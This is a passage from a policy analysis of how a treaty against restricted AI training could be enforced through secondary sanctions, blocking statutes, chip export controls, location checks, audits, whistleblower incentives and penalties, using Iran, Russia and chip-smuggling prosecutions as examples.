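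3. The Treasury usually warns banks in general terms. An alert of 5 October 2026 said that those still dealing with sanctioned Iranian banks could become targets at any time without notice.
4. Officials find that a particular bank knowingly did such business. Under the Iran rules, this includes a bank that should have known.
5. The Treasury either imposes strict conditions on the bank's American accounts or prohibits them and adds the bank to a public list, the CAPTA List.
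6. American banks close the accounts. Other foreign banks may also drop the bank, because they don't want to be next.

National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions* describes this procedure and its recent use against Iran's partners. The Treasury can also put the foreign bank on the SDN List, as it did with Turkey's Golden Global Investment Bank in September 2026. A separate anti-money-laundering law lets the Treasury close a bank's American accounts without a sanctions listing. In August it proposed doing this to the UAE business of Egypt's Banque Misr.

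### The different case of BNP Paribas

One of the best-known penalties on a foreign bank, against BNP Paribas of France, was for breaking primary sanctions. The bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions, including about $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*. By sending the payments through New York, it caused institutions there to provide services that American law prohibited.

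BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, forfeited $8.83 billion, paid a $140 million fine, and agreed to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved. If it had paid the same clients in euros through Paris, American prosecutors would probably have had no case.

Secondary sanctions can cover payments like those. A May 2026 U.S. executive order on Cuba, for example, exposes foreign banks to sanctions "even where a transaction has no U.S. nexus", according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Establishes New Cuba Sanctions Authority Including Secondary Sanctions Risk*.

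If the treaty state in the invented case forbade its banks to finance restricted training, an investor who hid the purpose of a payment could face a charge like BNP Paribas's, because the money goes through a bank there. A reseller that lied to its distributor about the buyer could also face charges. But the cloud firm didn't cause anyone in the treaty state to break the law, so secondary sanctions may be the only way to reach it.

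### What happened to trade with Iran?

Congress gave the Treasury the correspondent-account power against Iran in July 2010 and extended it to payments through Iran's central bank at the end of 2011. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. This drop overstates the effect of secondary sanctions, because the European Union imposed its own oil embargo in 2012.

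The second attempt is a better test because European governments opposed it. President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, while the EU encouraged its companies to stay in Iran. Most large companies left anyway. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. The French oil company Total, which abandoned a major gas project, said American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing operations. Britain, France and Germany created a special payment channel called INSTEX to protect trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

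The sanctions clearly changed how European companies behaved, but they had much less effect on the Iranian government, which by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreement's 3.67% limit. A ban on restricted AI development might work even if the developer isn't persuaded to stop. Iran could keep enriching with its own centrifuges, whereas a laboratory can't train a frontier model if nobody will sell or rent it chips.

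Iran also found helpers with less to lose from American sanctions. The Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012, and because the bank had already lost its American accounts, it became a main channel for payments between China and Iran. China now receives more than 80% of Iran's oil shipments, usually through indirect channels, according to Tang and Amiri (2026), in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) reports the Treasury's claim that Iran's payment networks use thousands of front companies.

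### Russia's banks and suppliers after December 2023

Executive Order 14114 of 22 December 2023 exposed foreign banks to US sanctions for handling significant transactions connected with Russia's military industry. A bank could be sanctioned even if it didn't know its conduct was prohibited, according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*. In June 2024 OFAC extended the sanctions risk to dealings with anyone blocked under the main Russia order, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Expands Reach Over Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024).

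Chinese customs figures allow a rough test of the first months. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were 15.7% lower than a year earlier, while its total exports were 7.5% lower. In April its exports to Russia were 13.5% lower than a year earlier, although its total exports were 1.5% higher. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter. These figures can't rule out other causes, such as weaker Russian demand, but the timing fits reports that Chinese and Turkish banks had begun delaying or refusing payments.

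The threat seems to have worked before the Treasury carried it out. The first foreign bank it sanctioned under the order was apparently Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, in January 2025. By then traders had adapted by using intermediaries in other countries and small regional banks with little dollar business. China's exports to Russia were about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2023. This suggests that general trade recovered within a year, though a rise in car exports could hide a fall in exports of machine tools for weapons factories.

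Some of the workarounds are now large businesses. In October 2026 the Treasury took action against the A7 network, a Russian-linked payment system that it says Iran also uses. National Law Review reports that the network's agents used false documents to disguise payments as ordinary trade and handled more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, or about $31 million a day. The run in the invented case uses 4,000 chips for 60 days, which would cost $23 million at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. A network of that size could move that much money in less than a day.

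### How often do sanctions succeed?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg produced the best-known count of how often sanctions work. In its 2007 edition, they examined 204 attempts to change a government's behaviour and judged 70 (34%) successful. Sanctions achieved modest policy changes about half the time, but only about 30% of attempts to weaken a country's military or force another major change succeeded.

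The result depends largely on how the researchers scored each case. They rated how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, each from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case in which the state got part of what it wanted and sanctions made a substantial contribution scored $3 \times 3 = 9$, so it counted as a success.

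Robert Pape thought this was much too generous. In 1997 he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and no other explanation was more convincing. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40. Elliott replied that sanctions and force often work together, so discarding every such case hides the contribution of sanctions. Her objection is reasonable, but Pape was right that a case decided mainly by military force is weak evidence about the effect of sanctions on their own.

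Both counts also largely omit threats that succeeded before any sanctions began. A later database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, was built partly to fix this and covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005.

These figures mainly measure whether a target government changed its policy, and none gives a success rate for making foreign companies abandon a customer. By that standard the 2018 sanctions on Iran failed, even though they drove out most of the large European companies. For a duty not to assist, the companies' response matters more, and the Iranian and Russian cases suggest that large firms withdraw quickly and smaller ones gradually replace some of them.

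### Laws that forbid compliance

Other governments can respond with a blocking statute. The EU adopted one in 1996 and extended it in August 2018 to cover the restored US sanctions on Iran. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws it lists, lets them sue for losses those laws cause, and bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

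*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) shows how awkward this is for a company. Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian state bank for about €2,000 a month. Its parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. When the United States reimposed the sanctions in November 2018, Telekom cancelled the contracts without giving a reason.

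The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests it was complying with the American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would expose the company to disproportionate losses. The court must also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply.

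A European company can therefore lose in court for obeying US sanctions, but it will often be more afraid of losing the American market. The fall in trade with Iran suggests that the statute did little to change this.

China's version may have more force, because the state can put more pressure on companies and their banks. Its commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed that June. But for years China quietly let its largest companies comply with American sanctions to protect their access to dollars, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Defy U.S. Sanctions*.

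That changed on 2 May 2026, when the ministry issued its first blocking order. It forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreigners in China. A bank in Shanghai could be fined in China for freezing a refinery's account, or lose its American accounts for keeping it open. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) says a company in this position can ask China for an exemption or OFAC for a licence.

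Private lawsuits add to the pressure. Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two American banks to buy oil, but the banks didn't complete the transfers. In early 2026, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money plus interest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Haiyue itself was not under sanctions. The cases were still pending when Morrison Foerster wrote.

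A third country could protect the laboratory in the invented case with a similar law. The cloud firm would then risk a penalty at home if it stopped the training run, and would risk losing its foreign business if it didn't. A treaty coalition that wanted the firm to stop would also have to negotiate with the firm's government.

### The argument over legality

Supporters of secondary sanctions argue that a state may decide whom to trade with. They say a foreign company has no general right to American chips, customers or bank accounts, so cutting off its access to them doesn't impose American law on it. They can cite *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua didn't breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

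Opponents reply that secondary sanctions use access to a market to regulate conduct with no link to the sanctioning state. If large banks can't survive without dollars, they have little choice but to comply. China's commerce ministry says that unilateral sanctions without UN authorisation have no basis in international law, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rare defiance of US sanctions sparks showdown over banks*. The EU imposes many unilateral sanctions itself, but it rejects foreign ones that try to govern European companies' lawful business elsewhere. The *Nicaragua* judgment doesn't settle this dispute, because the embargo in that case concerned direct trade between two countries.

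Trade treaties can also limit a state's freedom to close its market. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans and discrimination between members, with an exception for essential security interests. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review the use of that exception, but the United States insists that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

Secondary sanctions are easiest to defend legally when a state withholds its own goods or bank accounts, and much harder to defend when it fines or imprisons foreigners for acts with no connection to it. A coalition trying to stop restricted AI development would therefore have a stronger legal case if it only withheld chips and services.

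### Senator Sanders's hardware clause

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would put this kind of pressure on whole countries. Senator Sanders introduced it in March, six months before his superintelligence bill. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centres.

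Section 4 of the bill would make the Commerce Secretary ban exports of certain computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill would require at home. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country. The hardware includes chips and anything containing them, such as computers, storage and networking equipment, but only for use in AI data centres or for training or running AI models "at scale".

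This is an export control that depends on the importing country's laws, but it works much like a secondary sanction because a foreign government must choose between its own policy and American hardware. If the government kept its policy, a cloud firm in that country would lose access to new chips even if it had never served a dangerous laboratory.

The conditions go far beyond safety. The American laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or receive subsidies, they would have to use union labour, and local communities could reject them. Britain might pass a strict ban on superintelligence and still not meet the conditions if it subsidised a data centre.

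The export ban would start on the day the bill became law, but the American laws that foreign countries had to match wouldn't exist yet. Officials would have to compare foreign laws with a list of goals instead. Probably no country would qualify at first, not even Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands, whose cooperation a chip ban needs. The bill doesn't exempt allies or provide licences for individual companies.

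The text also leaves unclear which businesses would be affected. Section 3 defines an AI data centre partly by a power capacity above 20 megawatts, but that definition applies only "in this section". Section 4 uses the term without defining it, and neither section defines "at scale". A small hosting company would not know whether it was covered until the Commerce Department explained these terms.

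A trade dispute about shrimp suggests how the clause could be improved. From 1989 American law restricted shrimp imports from countries that didn't protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, partly because the United States was requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed different programmes of comparable effectiveness. The case concerned conservation and imports, so it wouldn't automatically protect an AI export ban. But the clause would be easier to defend, and easier for other countries to satisfy, if it required only that they effectively prevent dangerous training.

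LegisLetter's *Bill seeks sweeping AI data center freeze* (2026) lists no cosponsors for S. 4214 and no action after its referral to committee. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January 2027.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is narrower than S. 4214, which would ask a foreign government to rewrite much of its economic policy. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. According to The Vanguard USA, the department may also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, giving their governments a specific problem to fix.

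### A Chinese AI investor under sanctions

The United States has already sanctioned a foreign company for allegedly funding an AI developer, although the sanctions were over trade secret theft. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related entities. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

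China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the penalties bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds. The damage to reputation could be at least as serious for an investment firm that works with start-ups.

MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan and says it received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Because the sanctions were imposed without a trial, outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) notes that OFAC allowed until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with some of the entities, but not with Zhisuan. A sanctions law for restricted AI development could allow a similar period for winding down dealings with helpers, but it should also give helpers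 a quick way to challenge the evidence.

The law behind these sanctions covers significant trade-secret theft and support for it. It wouldn't cover the investor in the hypothetical case, who funds a dangerous training run without stealing anything. Congress would need to add a new ground for sanctions to reach that investor.

### What could deter the cloud firm?

Suppose the cloud firm charges $4 an hour for each of its 2,500 chips. Over 60 days it earns $14.4 million, of which a quarter, or $3.6 million, is profit. Suppose also that it makes $50 million a year from customers in the treaty state and would lose them for two years if it came under sanctions. If it cares only about money, it should refuse the contract when the probability of sanctions, $p$, is high enough that

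$$p > \frac{\text{profit from the contract}}{\text{loss from sanctions}} = \frac{3.6}{100} = 3.6\%$$

Even a small risk should deter this firm. But if the laboratory paid three times the normal price, the firm's profit would rise to $32.4 million, and the risk would have to exceed 32% to deter it. A new company with no customers in the treaty state would have almost nothing to lose, like Bank of Kunlun after 2012, so the treaty state would have to stop it from getting the chips.

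| Chokepoint | Effect on the cloud firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | It can't replace or expand its 2,500 chips | The ones it has can run for years |
| Chipmaking tools | None at first, but fewer substitutes become available | It takes years and needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation |
| Cloud markets | It loses customers in the treaty state | Some rivals have no customers there |
| Dollars | Its bank may drop it to protect its own accounts | It needs American support, and payments can move to other currencies |

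Chips offer the most promising leverage over foreign helpers, because a laboratory can't replace them with a front company or another currency. Threatening to withhold future chips would work best against a firm that plans to grow. It would do little against one that wants to earn as much as possible from its existing chips before they become obsolete, so the treaty state would need to control new sales early. Cutting a large international firm off from cloud markets would work faster. Threatening to cut off access to dollars would also help, but Iran and Russia have shown that determined customers can find other ways to pay.

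Withholding chipmaking tools matters mostly over the long term. It wouldn't stop the training run in the hypothetical case, but it could stop a third country from making the other threats useless by building its own chip supply.

### When the developer is in a major power

Secondary sanctions become much riskier when the developer is in a country that can retaliate. In August 2026 the Treasury announced new measures against Iran's foreign partners but did not list large Chinese financial institutions, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026). These institutions were an obvious target because China buys most of Iran's oil, but Trump was about to host Xi Jinping and wanted to preserve a trade truce. Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador quoted by Tang and Amiri, expected China to comply as little as possible without an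 open confrontation.

The same caution already affects AI. In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of building its Kimi K3 model by copying the outputs of a Claude model. Moonshot denies this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for firms that did such copying on an industrial scale. The Indian Express reported in *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* that China had threatened countermeasures. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List over such copying.

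The United States went ahead with the remote-access rule in November, even though China was likely to object. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule mainly restricts chips that need American permission anyway. Sanctions on a large Chinese bank would be a much bigger step and could hurt American companies as well as the laboratory.

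If the restricted developer were American and the United States stayed outside the treaty, the threat of losing access to the dollar would disappear. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could still withhold machines, chips or memory, and together they could badly damage American laboratories. But all four depend on the United States for their security, so they would be unlikely to try. Secondary sanctions are a poor way to force the United States or China to accept an agreement. If both accepted one, sanctions could help enforce it in other countries, because few companies or countries would give up both markets to serve one laboratory.

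## How would violations be found and punished?

Investigators would probably discover most violations through paperwork and insiders, often too late to stop the training. In the chip-smuggling cases American prosecutors have brought since 2025, the evidence includes purchase orders, bank records and emails, and some of the arrests came more than two years after the schemes began. The training run in the invented case lasts only 60 days. To stop it, a state would have to find the helpers before it ended, or make the penalties frightening enough that they refused to help.

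### Who is renting the computing?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do. The proposal, republished by Justia (2024), covers existing accounts as well as new ones.

The rule has never taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. The department could still finish the rule, because its legal basis, the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, is still in force, according to a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). A second part of the proposal would have made cloud firms report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. That part is less likely to be finished, because it came from the executive order that President Trump revoked in January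 2025.

An identity check would give the cloud firm in the invented case a company name, an address and a means of payment, but it wouldn't show whether the company was a front for the laboratory or what the chips were computing. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), shared the government's aim but called the proposed methods ineffective. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) complained that the rule ignored which firms have access to information about customers. This is a problem when a large provider sells capacity to a reseller and has no contact with the final user.

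Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University, were more favourable in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported the identity checks despite the checks' limitations, but wanted to delay monitoring of AI models until allies had adopted matching rules. That seems sensible, because a customer who dislikes American monitoring can rent from a foreign provider.

The November 2026 rule on remote access fills part of the gap for chips abroad. Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. American-headquartered companies can avoid some of the rule's licence requirements by filing monthly reports, which must name the parties and their ultimate parents and state the number of chips, according to National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule could also affect those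 who finance data centres. Banks may therefore start asking the same questions as chip sellers.

### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more within 30 days. They may not tell the customer, and the law protects them from being sued over the report. A similar system for computing, such as the reporting duty in the British draft, would be most useful for combining information from different firms. The cloud firm in the invented case knows of 2,500 chips and the reseller knows of 1,500. If both filed reports, an agency could see that one laboratory had 4,000.

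The banking system also shows how reporting rules can produce too many reports. Banks face large penalties for failing to report a suspicious customer and almost none for reporting an innocent one, so they report a lot. Together with casinos, money transmitters and other financial firms, they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of about 4% of reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and its figure leaves out searches of the database by investigators who never contact the bank, but most reports probably still receive little attention.

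An AI agency could avoid much of this by requiring reports only on large contracts. Far fewer customers rent hundreds of advanced chips than move $5,000 through a bank.

### Where are the chips?

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports that it is now part of the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act, and that the defence bill was still awaiting a final vote in early December.

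One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds means that the chip is at most $100t$ km away.

Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the chips reply to the server within 10 milliseconds, they are less than 1,000 km away. If they were in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The buyer can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chips are not in China, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection.

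Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. In late 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. This makes the claim of infeasibility less convincing, at least for customers who cooperate. A smuggler can disconnect the chips from the internet, which would be suspicious but wouldn't reveal where the chips had gone.

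Location checks also can't show who is using a chip or for what. They would help against the reseller, whose 1,500 chips might turn up in the wrong country, but they wouldn't help against the cloud firm, because its 2,500 chips would be where it said they were.

### Audits and inspections

An auditor can compare records that ought to agree, such as chips bought, chips installed, customers' bills and electricity used. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If each chip in the invented case needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 4,000 of them would use 6 megawatts day and night. A company that claimed to have 1,000 chips would struggle to explain using that much electricity. But its electricity use wouldn't show whether the chips were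 training a restricted model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors can look at the equipment itself, although abroad they usually need the host government's permission. The largest recent smuggling case shows how easy they are to fool. In December 2025 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for the server maker Super Micro, helped stage "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department inspection. The real ones had already gone to China, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the fakes and also tried to evade the company's own auditors.

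Inspectors should therefore switch servers on and make their chips sign a message, instead of reading labels. They wouldn't have to test every machine. If a tenth of the servers in a large data centre are fake, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

For 22 servers, this is about 90%. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, of course.

### Rewards and immunity for insiders

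Employees may know things that an inspector can't see, such as the purpose of a training run. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful export control case. It would also bar employers from dismissing or harassing them. Credible reports would have to trigger an investigation within 60 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed the House's approval.

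The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme for financial fraud and has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2011. An informant could earn $20 million to $60 million on a fine of $200 million. But because the award depends on what the government collects, an employee of a shell company with no money would get little or nothing. A fixed minimum award would be better for those cases.

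The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against people, such as employees of a laboratory or cloud firm, who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. On 3 August, Steptoe still listed the bill as only "introduced". Steptoe mentions no rewards for reporting in its summary.

Protection from dismissal isn't enough for someone who has already broken the law, such as the engineer in the invented case, who would risk prison by reporting the run. American competition law addresses this problem by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses and cooperates. A similar offer would give the engineer, the reseller and the investor each reason to worry that another would confess first. It might also let an important helper go free, so the law could deny immunity to whoever organised the scheme.

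### The enforcement record

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Seagate $300 million, a record for the agency, for selling Huawei about 7.4 million hard drives worth roughly $1.1 billion. Seagate could pay in instalments over five years, but it had to accept audits. BIS also imposed a five-year ban on Seagate's exports, then suspended the ban on condition that the company complied with the terms.

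Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025. Between 2015 and 2021, it and its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million of products to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university used an alias, but some of the company's employees in China knew who the customer was. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

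Most of the smuggling cases concern much smaller firms:

| Case | Conduct | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its owner (2025) | Exported Nvidia chips, or tried to, with false paperwork | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| Three people linked to Super Micro (2026) | Allegedly diverted servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one denial and one fugitive |
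| Zheng, Kelly and English (2026) | Allegedly sought chips for China through Thailand | Millions of dollars | Charges in March 2026 |
| Greg Lui (2026) | Allegedly shipped servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore | Over $300 million | Arrest in October 2026 |

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025, according to Fox News. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The court has set Sun's sentencing for September 2027, almost four years after the scheme began.

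The case against Lui illustrates the usual method and evidence. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports didn't need a licence at the time. One purchase order was for 27 servers, at about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged co-conspirator then emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Few smugglers will leave such direct evidence. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds a common pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

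The maximum sentences are long, but actual sentences can be far shorter. Lui faces up to 20 years for the export charge, 20 for money laundering and 10 for smuggling (Cybernews, *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*). In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so the extra day makes release possible after about ten months.

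Other governments have also started to prosecute. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, Tom's Hardware reported in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

#### The agency behind the cases

BIS has few people for this work. Congress gave the whole agency about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the sum in the Super Micro case alone. Before the increase, the agency had roughly 600 staff, perhaps 150 of them special agents. For years a single officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia, the region that appears in almost every smuggling case.

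An agency that polices a powerful industry needs some protection from that industry's lawyers, as well as money for more investigators. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times account summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after the company had become the centre of a political scandal.

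### How many chips get through?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this on public reports of smuggling and assumptions about what those reports leave out. Nobody has counted the chips, and the range is wide enough to support very different conclusions about how well the export controls work.

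The later prosecutions allow a rough check of the think tank's range. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment cost about $281,000 each, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips. The actual number in the Super Micro case is probably lower, because newer chips cost more, and the scheme covered more than one year. Still, if prosecutors are right about the total, the bottom of the range looks too low.

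The same figures give a rough estimate of the risk of being caught. At $35,000 each, 140,000 chips a year for two years would be worth about $9.8 billion. The Hao Global, Super Micro and Lui cases add up to about $3 billion, or 30% of that. Without Super Micro, the share is below 5%. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and some of the charges may fail in court. But a smuggler who isn't part of a very large scheme seems to have a good chance of avoiding prosecution.

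The amount of smuggling also depends on what Chinese companies can buy legally. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. A general ban on restricted AI development would close such legal routes and could make smuggling more profitable.

### Would a fine deter the reseller?

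After Lui's arrest an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition". Whether it is depends on the numbers. Suppose a reseller makes $5 million of profit on an illegal sale worth $100 million. The maximum civil fine under US export law is normally twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million. If the reseller cares only about money, the fine deters it when the probability of detection and full punishment, $p$, satisfies

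$$p > \frac{5}{200} = 2.5\%$$

That looks easy to achieve, even with the agency's current staff. But few violators pay the maximum. If $s$ is the share of the maximum that the authorities impose and $c$ is the share that they collect, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{5}{200 \times s \times c}$$

Seagate paid about 27% of the value of its sales, which is 13.6% of the maximum penalty. A settlement on the same terms would cost the reseller about $27 million. If the government collected only half of that amount, the risk of punishment would have to exceed about 37% to deter the reseller.

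| What happens if the authorities punish the reseller | Total loss | Risk needed to deter it |
|---|---:|---:|
| It pays the maximum fine | $200 million | 2.5% |
| It pays a settlement like Seagate's | $27 million | 18% |
| It pays half of that settlement | $14 million | 37% |
| It is a shell company with $3 million left | $3 million | No risk is high enough |
| It pays a settlement like Seagate's and loses its export privileges | $57 million | 9% |
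| It is the same shell company, but its owner goes to prison for two years | $13 million | 38% |

The fifth row assumes that the reseller earns $10 million a year from lawful exports and loses that income for three years. The last row assumes that the owner would give up $5 million to avoid each year in prison. Reasonable people could choose very different numbers, particularly for prison.

Cadence was an exception because a criminal fine and forfeiture were added to its civil penalty, bringing the total to about three times the value of its sales to the university. Under similar penalties, the reseller would lose over $300 million, so a 1.6% risk of punishment would be enough to deter it. Large companies with a reputation, assets and many lawful customers are therefore fairly easy to deter.

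Shell companies are the hardest to punish. The owner can move the profit abroad and abandon the company, so a larger fine or the loss of a licence makes little difference. Prison does make a difference if the police can arrest the owner, but one of the three Super Micro defendants is still a fugitive. A ban on working in the industry helps only if other sellers check for it. Regulators could also require new resellers to deposit money or buy insurance before they handle large quantities of advanced chips, so that a fine could still be collected if the owner abandoned the company.

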